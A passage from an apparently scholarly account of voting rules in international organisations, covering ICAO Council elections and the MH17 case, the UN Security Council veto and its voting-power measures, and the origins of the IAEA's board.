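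The other governments imposed those losses using their authority over their own airports, not through an ICAO vote, so a veto on the Council would not have protected Thailand. A good audit result, however, lets a small country's airline win the trust of dozens of foreign regulators without a separate inspection by each. This matters most to countries that have few other ways to reach the rest of the world. Gibertini reports that delegates at the November 2026 conference stressed how heavily small landlocked states depend on air links.

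### What holds the great powers

The largest aviation states can normally expect a seat on the council. In 2022, FlightGlobal reported, ten states won election to the first group with 147 to 152 votes each: Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Britain and the United States. ICAO announced the same ten for that group in 2025. The great powers can also opt out of standards, and they keep control of their routes.

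Some states have withheld overflight rights without leaving ICAO. The Transit Agreement, a side treaty from 1944, lets its parties' airlines fly over one another's territory and stop to refuel. Russia, China, Canada, Brazil and Indonesia are outside it. All have large territories or important positions on long-haul routes, so permission to cross their airspace is valuable, and they prefer to negotiate it case by case.

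The Soviet Union joined ICAO in November 1970, after 26 years outside. ICAO's voting rules had not changed, but Soviet interest in foreign routes had grown. By then the Soviet Union had negotiated air agreements with many Western governments, and its airline Aeroflot had been flying between Moscow and New York since 1968.

China was absent because of a dispute over which government represented it. The Republic of China, which moved to Taiwan in 1949, held China's membership for most of the next two decades. In November 1971, weeks after the UN General Assembly gave China's UN seat to the People's Republic, ICAO's Council recognised the People's Republic too. Beijing began to take part in 1974, and ICAO's Assembly elected it to the Council the same year.

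### Enlarging the Council

The Council began with 21 seats when the Convention had 52 signatories. Its members have since agreed to enlarge it five times.

| Year agreed | Seats | Year in force |
|---|---|---|
| 1961 | 27 | 1962 |
| 1971 | 30 | 1973 |
| 1974 | 33 | 1980 |
| 1990 | 36 | 2002 |
| 2016 | 40 | 2026 |

Even with 40 seats, only about a fifth of members sit on the Council at any time, compared with two fifths of the signatories at the start. The Government of Indonesia's decree ratifying the latest change, *Perpres Nomor 46 Tahun 2018* (2018), justifies it by the growth in membership and the increasing importance of air transport to many national economies.

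The ICAO Assembly approved a 40-seat Council in 2016 and set the number of ratifications needed at 128. ICAO announced that Ecuador provided the last one on 12 June 2026, and the amendment took effect at once. No single government could have stopped it, whereas any member of the League of Nations Council could block an amendment to the League's Covenant. Ratification still took almost ten years, even though the change posed little threat to anyone, because many parliaments had no reason to hurry.

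The Assembly filled the four new seats at an extraordinary session on 20 November 2026. Ethiopia and Türkiye each received 133 votes, Oman 125 and Indonesia 110, according to Ethiopian foreign ministry figures in allAfrica's *Ethiopia Wins Seat On Expanded UN Aviation Council With 133 Votes* (2026). TRT Haber's Turkish news report *Türkiye, Uluslararası Sivil Havacılık Örgütü Konsey üyeliğine seçildi* puts the number of votes cast at 158. All 40 members will serve until the next regular election in 2028 (Thome, *Ethiopia, Indonesia, Oman and Türkiye elected to ICAO Council*, 2026).

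### Russia's lost elections

Russia lost its place among the states of chief importance in 2022, after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Eleven states stood for the group's 11 seats, so Russia needed only a majority of the states voting, which was 86 votes. It received 80. The Assembly had never faced a vacancy of this kind and moved the seat to the regional group, FlightGlobal reported.

In September 2025 Russia tried again and received 87 of the 93 votes it needed, according to The Herald's *Russia fails to win back UN aviation council seat in rebuke* (2025). The thresholds imply that about 170 states voted in 2022 and about 185 in 2025, so Russia's share stayed at roughly 47% although it received more votes. GDN Online's *Moscow fails to win back UN aviation council seat in rebuke* reports that a Russian delegate called for a repeat ballot, which the Assembly did not accept.

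The ballot is secret, so outsiders cannot know which governments voted against Russia or why. The invasion was surely the main reason. Before the 2025 vote, the Council had also condemned Russia for interfering with satellite navigation signals, and the transport ministers of Lithuania, Latvia and Estonia had jointly appealed to members. *Russia blocked from ICAO Council*, published by the Lithuanian Ministry of Transport and Communications, describes the appeal. Secrecy probably helped too, because a small state that depends on Russia could vote against it without having to explain itself, which it could not do under consensus.

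Russia stayed in ICAO. Its aviation regulator called the 2022 result "political and temporary" and said it would keep working with the organisation. According to the Ukrainian news report *Россия после двух провалов даже не решилась баллотироваться в Совет ИКАО* (УНН), Russia did not stand for any of the four new seats in November 2026, and Ukraine's foreign ministry presented this as a success in isolating Moscow.

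Russia's two defeats show that members can remove a major aviation power from the Council and keep it in the organisation, but not that this would work with every such power. ICAO can function without Russia on its Council, and Russia lost no routes or exemptions when it lost its seat. Members have never tried to remove the United States or China, whose withdrawal from ICAO would do far more damage.

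### The ruling on flight MH17

On 17 July 2014 a missile brought down Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine, killing all 298 people on board. A Dutch-led investigation concluded in 2016 that a Buk missile system brought in from Russia had fired the missile from separatist-held territory. Russia denies any involvement. The Netherlands and Australia, which had lost many citizens, could not sue Russia directly at the International Court of Justice because Russia does not recognise its jurisdiction (Stars and Stripes, 2025).

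The two governments turned to the Chicago Convention instead. Article 84 lets the Council rule on disputes about the Convention, and Russia had accepted that article with the rest of the treaty. In March 2022 the two governments brought a case alleging a breach of Article 3 bis, which requires states to refrain from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight. The Assembly had added that article in 1984, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner. Wong and Dreyfus (2023), the Australian ministers responsible, announced the Council's March 2023 decision that it had jurisdiction.

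On 12 May 2025 the Council found against Russia. The Dutch government spoke of a "large majority", according to The Kyiv Independent's *International Civil Aviation Organization rules Russia responsible for downing MH17*. ICAO noted that this was the first time the Council had decided the merits of a dispute between members. It had been able to do so by majority vote for almost 80 years, which suggests that its members, who are governments with their own quarrels, greatly preferred negotiation.

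The Netherlands and Australia asked the Council to order Russia to enter talks on reparation. The Council issued its formal decision on 30 June, and Russia appealed to the International Court of Justice on 18 September, according to the American Society of International Law (ASIL). Russia could be a party there after all, because Article 84 provides for appeals. Russia argued that the Convention does not apply to armed conflict and that investigators had disregarded its evidence, The Moscow Times (2025) reported. The first is a serious legal argument, because Article 89 preserves the freedom of action of states affected by war. But applying Article 89 to an airliner from a country outside the conflict would leave Article 3 bis with little force where passengers most need it.

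An appeal suspends a Council decision of this kind. In November 2026 a spokeswoman for Russia's foreign ministry said that the ruling was frozen and that the court had moved on to the merits, according to *Россия в суде ООН намерена вскрыть предвзятость расследователей по MH17* (2026), a report by the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ. She called the Council politically biased and under Western control, but said she was confident that the court would be impartial.

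If Russia loses and still refuses to comply, the Convention provides for the Assembly to suspend its voting rights. That is a mild penalty for a state with one vote out of 193 and no Council seat. Like the League over Manchuria, ICAO can rule against a member but cannot make it comply. Japan responded by leaving the League, but Russia has stayed in ICAO and is using its appeal procedure, most likely because the ruling has done it little harm so far. If Russia left, other members would no longer have a duty to recognise its certificates and licences, and Russian airlines still fly to China, Türkiye and the Gulf.

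### Market access and near-universal membership

The Cook Islands and every member of the United Nations except Liechtenstein belong to ICAO. The theory that states join for access to air routes fits Liechtenstein, which has no airport, but not Andorra, which also has none and joined in 2001.

A stronger objection is that states can get market access without joining ICAO. The Soviet Union flew to Western capitals for years without being a member. Taiwan has no seat because of China's opposition, but its main airport handles more than 40 million passengers a year. Taiwan follows ICAO's standards without a vote on them because foreign airlines and regulators expect it to. Market access therefore better explains why governments apply the standards than why they join.

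Joining ICAO adds little burden for a state that has to follow most of its standards anyway. Membership brings a vote, technical help and some chance of a Council seat, and members of the United Nations tend to join its agencies routinely. The International Monetary Fund has about 190 members even though it gives the United States hundreds of times as many votes as each of its smallest members. Small states join bodies with very different voting rules, so ICAO's near-universal membership is weak evidence that one state, one vote attracts them.

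The voting rule probably mattered more to the United States, mainly because ICAO could not allocate routes. If the Chicago conference had given ICAO that power and kept majority voting, the United States would very likely have stayed out or demanded a veto. Small states would then have had either an equal vote in a body without the world's largest aviation power or a weaker position in one that included it.

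## The great-power veto in the UN Security Council, 1945 to 2026

The UN Security Council, which is responsible for international peace and security, can authorise military force against a country or require every UN member to cut off trade with it. Any of the Council's five permanent members can veto such a decision. The United States accepted majority voting in civil aviation because the aviation body had no power over routes, but in 1945 both it and the Soviet Union insisted on a veto before they would join a body with power over war and sanctions.

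### The Yalta formula

In 1944, American, British, Soviet and Chinese officials drafted most of the UN's design at Dumbarton Oaks in Washington. They wanted the great powers to have permanent Council seats and a veto, but could not agree whether a great power should be able to veto action in its own disputes. The Soviet Union wanted the veto to apply without exception.

Roosevelt, Churchill and Stalin agreed on the Security Council's voting rules at Yalta in February 1945. Procedural decisions needed any seven of the Council's 11 votes. All other decisions needed seven votes, including those of all five permanent members. A party to a dispute had to abstain from decisions on settling it peacefully, but could vote on sanctions or force.

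In that last respect, the formula protected an aggressor better than the League of Nations had. When the League's Assembly condemned Japan in 1933, Japan's vote did not count. A permanent member of the Security Council could veto sanctions against itself.

The Soviet Union had good reason to insist on a veto. It expected to be in a small minority in the new organisation, and the League had expelled it in 1939. The US government needed the support of two thirds of the Senate, which had rejected League membership over a standing promise to defend other members. The UN Charter contains no such promise. Members agree to carry out the Council's decisions, but the United States can veto those. The Senate approved the Charter in July 1945 by 89 votes to two, though the veto was not the only reason, since the war had also changed American opinion.

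The great powers also expected to supply most of the troops. According to *Living with the Veto* (2026), by the research group Security Council Report, other governments understood that the great powers should be able to block measures that might involve their own forces.

### The San Francisco conference

The conference that wrote the Charter opened in San Francisco on 25 April 1945, and fifty states took part. Each had one vote, and substantive decisions needed two thirds of the votes cast. In principle, the smaller states had enough votes to rewrite the Yalta formula.

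Australia's foreign minister, Herbert Evatt, led the opposition to the veto formula. He was reluctantly prepared to accept a veto over sanctions and force, but saw no good argument for a veto over peaceful settlement. Under the formula, a single great power with no part in a dispute could stop the Council from recommending mediation, even if both parties and the other ten Council members wanted it. *Forde and Evatt to Chifley* (1945), a cable to Australia's acting prime minister, reports that 14 delegations strongly supported Evatt's view in the first debate. Only the four sponsoring governments (the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China) and five others opposed it. South Africa and France said they would accept the formula to keep the great powers united.

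The smaller states then sent the sponsors a list of 23 questions about what the veto covered. The sponsors disagreed among themselves. On 1 June the Soviet ambassador told the other sponsors that a permanent member could veto even the discussion of a dispute, as Forde and Evatt reported three days later. The United States would not accept this, and Stalin gave way on 6 June after President Truman's envoy, Harry Hopkins, raised it with him in Moscow.

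The sponsors published a joint statement the next day, which the United Nations yearbook for 1946–47 reprints. It confirmed that no single member could prevent the Council from discussing a dispute. But the veto would apply to almost everything after that, beginning with a decision to investigate, because an investigation might start a "chain of events" that ended in enforcement. If members disagreed about whether a question was procedural, the veto applied to that decision as well. A permanent member could therefore veto twice, first to have the matter treated as substantive and then to defeat it.

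The sponsors also argued that they were removing vetoes rather than creating them, because every member of the League's Council had held one. They acknowledged that Article 15 of the League's Covenant did not count the votes of the parties to a dispute, but said that the League had handled most disputes under Article 11, which did.

Australia's amendment, which would have removed the veto from peaceful settlement, was defeated in mid-June by 20 votes to ten, with 15 abstentions and five delegations absent. In *Evatt to Chifley*, Evatt (1945) called this "remarkable evidence of general approval" for his view, because Belgium, Canada and India had abstained after supporting it in debate. He was right that many delegations disliked the formula. But even if all 15 abstainers and the five absentees had voted with Australia, the result would have been 30 to 20, which is 60% and short of two thirds.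 The committee then approved the Yalta formula by 30 votes to two, with Colombia and Cuba against and 15 abstentions.

Senator Tom Connally of the US delegation had told the objectors that they could go home and report that they had defeated the veto, but would also have to say that they had torn up the Charter. He then tore up his copy. The smaller states had no comparable threat. In a cable sent before the vote, Evatt predicted that most countries would yield under great pressure and hope for improvement later. He also promised that Australia's protest would not endanger the Charter, which meant Australia would sign either way. The question of pressure was still sensitive in 1946, when Cuba's delegate claimed that the great powers had forced the veto on the small ones and several Latin American delegates resented the suggestion.

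### What the objectors received

The smaller states did not change the veto, but they won several other concessions. The most valuable was probably Article 51, which preserves a state's right to defend itself, alone or with allies, until the Council has acted. If a veto stops the Council from helping a victim of attack, the victim can still legally ask other states for help. Article 51 is also the legal basis for military alliances such as NATO.

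They also widened the powers of the General Assembly, where every member has one vote. Article 10 lets it discuss anything within the scope of the Charter and make recommendations, although it is not supposed to make them on a dispute that the Council is handling. Canada obtained Article 44, which lets a state that the Council asks for troops take part in deciding how to use them. Article 44 has had no effect, because governments never concluded the agreements that were meant to provide the Council with troops.

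The Charter has no withdrawal clause, but the conference adopted a declaration that the UN would not compel a member to stay if exceptional circumstances made it want to leave. The declaration expressly covered cases where a member could not accept a Charter amendment or where a widely supported amendment failed for lack of ratification. A small state that had accepted the veto in the hope of later reform therefore had an acknowledged way to leave if reform never came.

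### The Charter's voting articles

These are the main rules now in force in the United Nations Charter.

| Article | Subject | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| 23 | Membership of the Council | Five permanent members named in the text, and ten that the Assembly elects for two years, with no immediate re-election |
| 27 | Procedural decisions | Any nine votes |
| 27 | All other decisions | Nine votes, with no permanent member against |
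| 108 | Amending the Charter | Two thirds of the Assembly's members, then ratification by two thirds of UN members, including all five permanent members |
| 109 | Calling a conference to review the Charter | Two thirds of the Assembly's members and any nine members of the Council |

Read literally, Article 27 requires the "concurring votes" of the permanent members, so an abstention by any of them would defeat a proposal. Since 1946, however, the Council has not counted abstentions as vetoes, and the International Court of Justice upheld this practice in 1971. This lets a permanent member show disapproval without taking responsibility for blocking a proposal. In October 2025, for example, Russia and China abstained on an American resolution that favoured Morocco's claim to Western Sahara, and it passed. The Council has largely stopped applying the rule that a party to a dispute must abstain.

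The ten elected members can also block a proposal if seven of them vote against it or abstain. It then falls short of the nine votes it needs, even if all five permanent members support it. Governments sometimes call this power the "sixth veto". It is hard to use because the elected members come from different regions and have different allies.

A permanent member's vote against a proposal counts as a veto only if the proposal would otherwise have passed (UK government, *Vetoed draft resolutions in the UN Security Council*, 2015). In December 2014 the United States voted against a draft on Palestinian statehood, but this was not a veto because the draft received only eight of the nine votes it needed. American diplomats had worked to keep it below nine, since a veto would have been embarrassing.

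Article 108 lets each permanent member veto any change to the veto. *Voting rights in treaties* (Schouten, Balasubramaniam and Love, 2024) gives its text alongside the rules of many other bodies. Each permanent member can also block amendments from a review conference under Article 109, because they need the same ratifications. The founders promised the objectors that the Assembly would consider such a conference at its tenth annual session. In 1955 the Assembly agreed to hold one at an appropriate time, but it has never set a date.

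### How much a vote is worth

Two standard measures of voting power count the cases in which a member's vote decides the outcome, but they count different cases and give quite different results for the Security Council.

The Shapley-Shubik index, from 1954, is based on members supporting a proposal one at a time. In every possible order of the 15 members, exactly one member turns a losing group into a winning one. A member's index is the share of orders in which that member does so.

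An elected member is decisive only if it comes ninth, after all five permanent members and exactly three of the other nine elected ones. The chance of coming ninth is 1 in 15. There are 3,003 possible sets of eight members that could come before it, and 84 of them contain all five permanent members. The elected member's index is therefore

$$\frac{1}{15} \times \frac{84}{3003} \approx 0.0019$$

or 0.19%. The ten elected members have about 1.9% between them, which leaves 98.1% for the permanent members, or 19.6% each.

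The Banzhaf index, which the lawyer John Banzhaf popularised in the 1960s, does not depend on the order in which members join a group. A winning group is one that can pass a proposal, and a member is essential to it if the proposal would fail without that member. The index is a member's share of all the cases in which a member is essential. On the Security Council, a winning group consists of all five permanent members and at least four elected ones. There are 848 such groups, and each permanent member is essential to all of them. An elected member is essential only to groups of exactly nine, and each elected member belongs to 84 of those. The total is 5 × 848 + 10 × 84 = 5,080 cases. A permanent member's share is 848/5,080, or 16.7%, and an elected member's is 84/5,080, or 1.65%.

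A permanent member is about 105 times as powerful as an elected one by the first measure and about ten times by the second, because the two measures weight large majorities differently. Under the first, a permanent member that comes last of all 15 is always decisive, since the other 14 cannot pass anything without it. It comes last in one order out of 15, and those orders account for 6.7 percentage points of its 19.6% share of power. The Banzhaf index counts the group of all 15 only once among 848 groups. It gives much more weight to the 210 groups of exactly nine, in which an elected member is as essential as a permanent one.

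The same calculation shows what elected members gained when the Council grew from 11 to 15 seats in 1965 and the threshold rose from seven votes to nine.

| Share of voting power | Shapley-Shubik, 1945 | Shapley-Shubik, now | Banzhaf, 1945 | Banzhaf, now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each permanent member | 19.7% | 19.6% | 18.1% | 16.7% |
| Each elected member | 0.22% | 0.19% | 1.59% | 1.65% |
| All elected members together | 1.3% | 1.9% | 9.5% | 16.5% |

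The enlargement made almost no difference to the power of each elected member, but it did add seats. Even so, 188 states now compete for ten elected seats, and more than 50 UN members have never held one.

Neither index accounts for who writes the proposals. The United States, Britain and France draft a large share of the Council's resolutions, and the drafter decides what the others can vote on. The indices also leave out outside pressure, such as the extra American aid that elected members tend to receive while they serve, and they ignore which members tend to vote together. If every member voted by tossing a coin, only 2.6% of proposals would pass. In 2024, a bad year, the Council adopted 46 resolutions while permanent members vetoed seven drafts. Diplomats settle most texts before the vote and drop many that would fail. Forethought's description of the Council's rule as "gridlock by default"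 therefore fits the coin-tossing model better than the actual Council.

### Who has used the veto

The table below combines the vetoes listed in the *Overview of vetoes cast from 1946 to present* (2026), which runs to 7 April 2026, with those of 17 September and 30 October. It leaves out two vetoes from private meetings in 1953 and 1996, for which the official record lists no country.

| Permanent member | All vetoes | Since 1990 | On applications to join the UN |
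|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, then Russia | 158 | 44 | 51 |
| United States | 94 | 27 | 7 |
| Britain | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| China | 23 | 20 | 2 |
| France | 18 | 0 | 0 |

In the UN's first two decades most members leaned towards the West, so the United States could usually defeat a proposal with other states' votes and never used its veto. The Soviet Union vetoed often. Decolonisation then changed the membership. The United States cast its first veto in March 1970 and has since used the veto more than any other permanent member, most often to protect Israel. Britain and France last used theirs in December 1989, when they joined the United States in blocking criticism of the US invasion of Panama. China rarely vetoes alone, and Russia joined all 15 vetoes that China cast between 2007 and 2025.

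These totals are a poor measure of how much the veto obstructs. Some vetoes happen only because a government put forward a doomed draft to make a rival block it in public. A more serious problem is that the totals exclude proposals that nobody put forward because a veto was certain.

### Ways around the veto

In January 1950, the Soviet Union began to boycott the Council because the Republic of China, by then confined to Taiwan, still held China's seat. North Korea invaded South Korea in June. With no Soviet delegate there to veto the resolution, the Council recommended that members help defend the South. The Soviet delegate returned in August, and no permanent member has tried a long boycott since.

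The Soviet delegate's return blocked further Council action on Korea, so the United States turned to the General Assembly. In November 1950 the Assembly adopted the Uniting for Peace resolution, which allows it to meet in emergency session and recommend measures, including the use of force, when a veto prevents the Council from acting against a threat to peace. The Council can call such a session by a procedural vote, which no one can veto. It called one in 1956 after Britain and France vetoed a call for Israel to withdraw from Egypt, which they were about to attack themselves. The Assembly demanded a ceasefire and sent the first large UN peacekeeping force. Britain and France withdrew, though American financial pressure on Britain probably mattered more than the Assembly's votes.

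Russia was much less exposed to that kind of pressure when it invaded Ukraine in February 2022. It vetoed a Council resolution the day after the invasion began. The Council then called an emergency session of the General Assembly over Russia's objection, and the Assembly voted 141 to five to demand that Russia withdraw. Russia ignored the demand, and the Assembly can recommend sanctions but cannot require members to impose them.

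Liechtenstein, with about 40,000 people, used the anger over that veto to revive an older proposal for the General Assembly to debate each veto. The Assembly adopted the resolution by consensus in April 2022, with the United States, Britain and France among its 83 sponsors. The Assembly must now hold a debate within ten working days of any veto, unless it is already meeting in emergency session on the same subject. The country that cast the veto may speak first but does not have to explain itself. So far, every country that has cast a veto has chosen to speak.

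One of these debates took place on 1 October 2026, after Russia and China vetoed an American draft to extend the work of a UN panel monitoring sanctions on Iran. Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026) reports that a Chinese diplomat blamed the impasse on the United States, which had abandoned the 2015 nuclear deal and twice attacked Iran during negotiations. The Assembly's president, Khalilur Rahman, said that the debates could not substitute for effective Council action. The debates also do not seem to deter permanent members, who vetoed more drafts in 2024, two years after the rule began, than in any year since 1986.

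France and Mexico have proposed that permanent members voluntarily refrain from vetoes in cases of mass atrocity, and 107 governments support the proposal. A related code of conduct has the support of 130 UN members. France supports both, while Britain supports only the code. China, Russia and the United States, the three permanent members that still cast vetoes, have signed neither.

### Changing the rule

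Attempts to amend the veto began almost at once. In a General Assembly debate in December 1946, Carlos Romulo of the Philippines said he was baffled that the United States denounced the veto while voting against every effort to remove it (United Nations, 1946).

Members have changed the Council's composition only once. By 1963 new African and Asian states had more than doubled the UN's membership, and they wanted more seats. The Assembly approved four more by 97 votes to 11. Among the permanent members, only China voted in favour. France and the Soviet Union voted against, and the United States and Britain abstained. Any of the five could have stopped the change by refusing to ratify it, but all of them ratified. It took effect on 31 August 1965, according to a United Nations note on the Charter's amendments. The permanent members gave up little, since they kept the veto, and none wanted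 to be the one that denied seats to dozens of new states whose support it was competing for.

Today's reform proposals go further and divide the wider membership as well as the permanent five. Brazil, Germany, India and Japan want permanent seats, and some of their neighbours are determined to prevent that. African governments want at least two permanent seats, with a veto for as long as any member has one. In 2024 the United States endorsed two permanent seats for Africa, but without the veto. Governments have negotiated Council reform in a dedicated General Assembly forum since 2009, and in September 2024 they promised to intensify their efforts on the veto. Security Council Report concludes that the veto will likely stay in its current form for the foreseeable future.

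### Keeping the great powers in

The best argument for the veto is that no permanent member has ever left the UN. Of the seven states that held or were offered a permanent seat in the League of Nations, only two were members throughout. The Soviet Union was constantly outvoted in the UN's early years, but it ended its 1950 boycott of the Security Council after seven months.

The veto was much more clearly necessary to get the United States and the Soviet Union to join the UN in 1945 than to keep them in since. The evidence that it has kept them in is inconclusive. Great powers also stay in bodies where they have no veto, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization. Russia has stayed in the UN even though the General Assembly condemned it over Ukraine, as the League's Assembly condemned Japan over Manchuria. But the condemnation of Russia carried no binding sanctions, because Russia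 could veto those, whereas Italy left the League after its members imposed sanctions on it. American conduct also suggests that the veto helps keep great powers in. The United States withdrew from the World Health Organization, where it had one vote among nearly 200, in January 2026, but kept its UN seat.

Critics of the veto mainly object that the Council can do nothing when a permanent member is involved. This is plainly true of Ukraine, but abolishing the veto would have changed little there. A majority could have ordered Russia to withdraw, but Russia would have refused, and the other members would still have had to decide whether to fight a nuclear power. The League of Nations had a similar experience over Manchuria and Ethiopia.

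The veto does more avoidable harm when a permanent member is protecting a friendly government than when it is fighting a war of its own. Russia has vetoed 18 drafts on Syria since 2011, including some on cross-border aid. Between 1974 and 1981 the United States, Britain and France jointly vetoed ten drafts on South Africa and its occupation of Namibia. Permanent members would not have gone to war with one another if those drafts had passed. Evatt wanted to limit the veto in roughly this way, although his amendment covered only peaceful settlement and would have left most votes on sanctions subject to the veto.

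The effect of a veto also depends on what happens if no resolution passes. On 30 October 2026 the Council had to decide the future of its 35-year-old peacekeeping mission in Western Sahara, whose mandate was about to expire. An American draft would have closed the mission the following April and endorsed Moroccan sovereignty (Lederer, *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated*, 2026). It received 11 votes in favour (The Rio Times, *Russia Vetoes US Sahara Draft Backed by 11*, 2026), but Russia vetoed it. A Russian draft to extend the mission for a year then got three votes, with one against and 11 abstentions, so the United States did not need its veto. The mandate expired the next day, an outcome neither side had proposed.

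The negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran deliberately chose a default that prevented a veto from blocking the return of sanctions. The Council had imposed the sanctions after the International Atomic Energy Agency referred Iran's nuclear programme to it, and the deal lifted them. If a party to the deal reported a serious breach, they would return automatically unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that decision and so ensure that the sanctions returned. Britain, France and Germany triggered the procedure in 2025, and Russia and China could not stop it. Russia and China could still veto the renewal of the monitoring panel, which had an expiry date, and they did. Lederer (2026), in *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring*, gives the vote as 11 to two with two abstentions, and notes that the sanctions remain in effect.

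### Why small states joined anyway

The UN began with 51 members and now has 193, which is nearly every state that could join. Only Indonesia has ever left. It withdrew in January 1965 because Malaysia, with which it was in conflict, had won an elected seat on the Council. Indonesia returned the following year.

The veto has blocked more states from joining the UN than it has deterred from applying. The 60 vetoes on membership applications kept out Italy, Japan and Jordan for years, among others, and Bangladesh until 1974. In 1955 the two Cold War camps agreed to admit 16 states in a single package. The United States vetoed Palestine's application in April 2024. Rejected governments generally kept applying, so they evidently still valued membership after being vetoed.

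The founding members probably could not have had a UN that included both the United States and the Soviet Union without accepting a veto. Several were eager to join before they knew the voting rule. Invitations to San Francisco went only to states that had declared war on Germany or Japan by 1 March 1945, and Turkey, Egypt and a number of Latin American countries did so in the preceding weeks. The sponsors did not publish the Yalta formula until 5 March. Later applicants could not renegotiate the rules of the existing organisation, and staying out would not have weakened the veto.

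Membership also gave small states benefits that the veto did not affect: recognition for new states, an equal vote in the General Assembly, and a say in the UN's budget and elections. Recognition alone was worth a great deal to former colonies. The Council can bind members that have no seat on it, so small states have reason to fear its decisions as well as its inaction, and the veto makes binding decisions rarer. Some small states can also count on an ally's veto, as Israel has with the United States and Syria long did with Russia.

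Switzerland is the clearest case of a small state that chose to stay out of the UN for decades. Its government worried that having to apply the Council's sanctions would compromise its neutrality, and in 1986 three quarters of its voters rejected membership. In 2002 its voters narrowly agreed to join. By then Switzerland was applying UN sanctions voluntarily, and the veto had not changed since the 1986 vote.

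## From the Baruch Plan to the International Atomic Energy Agency, 1946 to 2026

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites to check that governments are not using civil programmes to make weapons. Its 35-member Board of Governors can find by a simple majority that a country has broken its inspection agreement, and no government can veto the finding. But only the UN Security Council can order all UN members to impose sanctions, and any of its five permanent members can veto them. In 1946 the United States had proposed that no country be able to veto punishments either.

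### The Baruch Plan

In January 1946 the UN General Assembly set up an Atomic Energy Commission, with the 11 members of the Security Council plus Canada, to work out how to control the atomic bomb. The United States was then the only country with the bomb. In March, a group of American officials and scientists under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal concluded that inspection alone would fail. The same plant can make fuel for a reactor or material for a bomb, so inspectors would have to guess what a government intended. The group proposed an international authority that would run all the dangerous activities itself, from uranium mining to the production of bomb-grade material. Any government caught running such a plant would be in breach, whatever its intentions.

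Bernard Baruch, the financier whom President Truman chose to present the plan, added penalties to it. He told the commission on 14 June 1946 that there must be "no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements" on atomic energy. The permanent members would have kept their veto on everything else. The United States would share its knowledge in stages. It would stop making bombs and dispose of its stockpile only once the control system was working.

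Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. A treaty would ban nuclear weapons, and its parties would destroy their stocks within three months after it took effect. Each government would punish violations under its own laws, and the commission would work out international controls separately. The Soviet Union refused any change to the veto.

On 30 December the commission approved a report based on the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the commission could only make recommendations to the Security Council, where in June 1948 the Soviet Union vetoed a resolution approving the plan. The General Assembly endorsed the plan that November but had no power to impose it.

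### Why the plan failed

Baruch thought a ban without certain punishment would be worthless. Acheson thought the veto clause added little, because punishing a great power for building bombs would mean war, and states willing to go to war would not need the Security Council's permission. He also feared the clause would give the Soviet Union an easy reason to refuse. Gromyko did attack the clause as a breach of the UN Charter.

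The order of disarmament and inspection was probably a bigger obstacle than the veto. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and given up its bomb programme while the United States still had bombs, and a largely pro-Western majority would have influenced when the Americans had to give theirs up. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have destroyed its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building some. Dropping the veto clause would have solved neither problem. *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew 2026) describes the commission's six years as nearly fruitless debate about how much access inspectors would have and what they could measure, which suggests that the veto was not the main difficulty.

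The Soviet Union also had a good outside option. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and it produced a successful test four years later. He may never have been willing to give up that programme for any plan the United States could accept.

### Negotiating the statute

President Eisenhower revived the idea of an international agency in December 1953, in a much less ambitious form. The agency would receive nuclear material from governments, distribute it for peaceful use and check that the recipients did not make weapons with it, but it would not own the world's nuclear industry.

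The United States drafted a statute with seven other states, showed it to the Soviet Union in July 1955, and sent it to 84 governments for comment. The draft proposed a board of 16, with five seats for the most important contributors of material and technical help, five for other major producers and contributors, and six for members elected by the whole membership. If the board voted by majority, the suppliers could always outvote the countries they supplied, so the number of seats for each group mattered as much as a veto would have elsewhere.

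Burma warned of a "monopoly" by a few countries. India's delegate said domination by a few industrial states would produce "a colonial situation as bad or worse" than any before it. Belgium, which controlled the Congo's rich uranium mines, answered that there would be no agency without the producers. According to Mayhew, Israel complained that no other major international organisation chose its governing body in such a tortuous way.

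Twelve states, including India, Brazil and the Soviet Union, settled on a compromise in Washington in 1956. The board would have 23 members:

- the five most advanced in nuclear technology
- the most advanced member in each region that those five did not cover, which meant five more
- two other uranium producers and one supplier of technical help
- ten elected members

India had proposed dividing the world into eight regions, and the final formula stayed close to India's list of regions. The suppliers and other technically advanced states still had 13 of the 23 seats, but one of the 13 now went to India, as the most advanced state in South Asia, and another to Brazil. This surely made the compromise easier for both to accept, though it did nothing for less advanced countries.

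More than 80 states then met in New York to approve the statute. The Philippines proposed turning the three seats for producers and suppliers into elected ones, but did not press for a vote because it did not want to endanger the agency. Egypt, Ethiopia, Indonesia and Syria asked for two guaranteed elected seats for Africa and the Middle East. South Africa's delegate later recalled that the vote was tied, so the proposal failed.

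India also objected to the planned inspections, which would apply to countries that accepted help but not to the suppliers or the states with nuclear weapons. It particularly worried that the agency would control the plutonium that reactors produce. The final text lets a country keep this plutonium for peaceful use under inspection and deposit only what it does not need. All the participants eventually supported the statute. *Atoms for Peace* (Bechhoefer and Stein, 1957) called this "a truly remarkable result" for a subject so close to national security.

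Seventy states signed the agency's statute on 26 October 1956. To take effect, it needed 18 ratifications, including those of at least three of the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and Canada, so no single one of these five could block the agency by refusing to ratify. The agency came into existence on 29 July 1957.

### The voting rules

The Board runs the Agency between the annual meetings of the General Conference, in which every member has a seat. Each state represented in either body has one vote there. The main rules, from the IAEA's published statute, are as follows.

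| Decision | Agreement needed |
|---|---|
| Most Board decisions, including a finding that a state has broken its obligations | A majority of votes cast |
| The amount of the budget | Two thirds of votes cast in the Board, then two thirds in the General Conference |
| Suspending a member's rights | A Board recommendation, then two thirds of votes cast in the General Conference |
| Amending the statute | Two thirds of votes cast in the General Conference, then acceptance by two thirds of all members |

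Abstentions do not count as votes cast, so a proposal can pass with fewer than 18 of the Board's 35 votes. The Board can also require a two-thirds majority on other questions, as it does when it chooses the Agency's head, the Director General.

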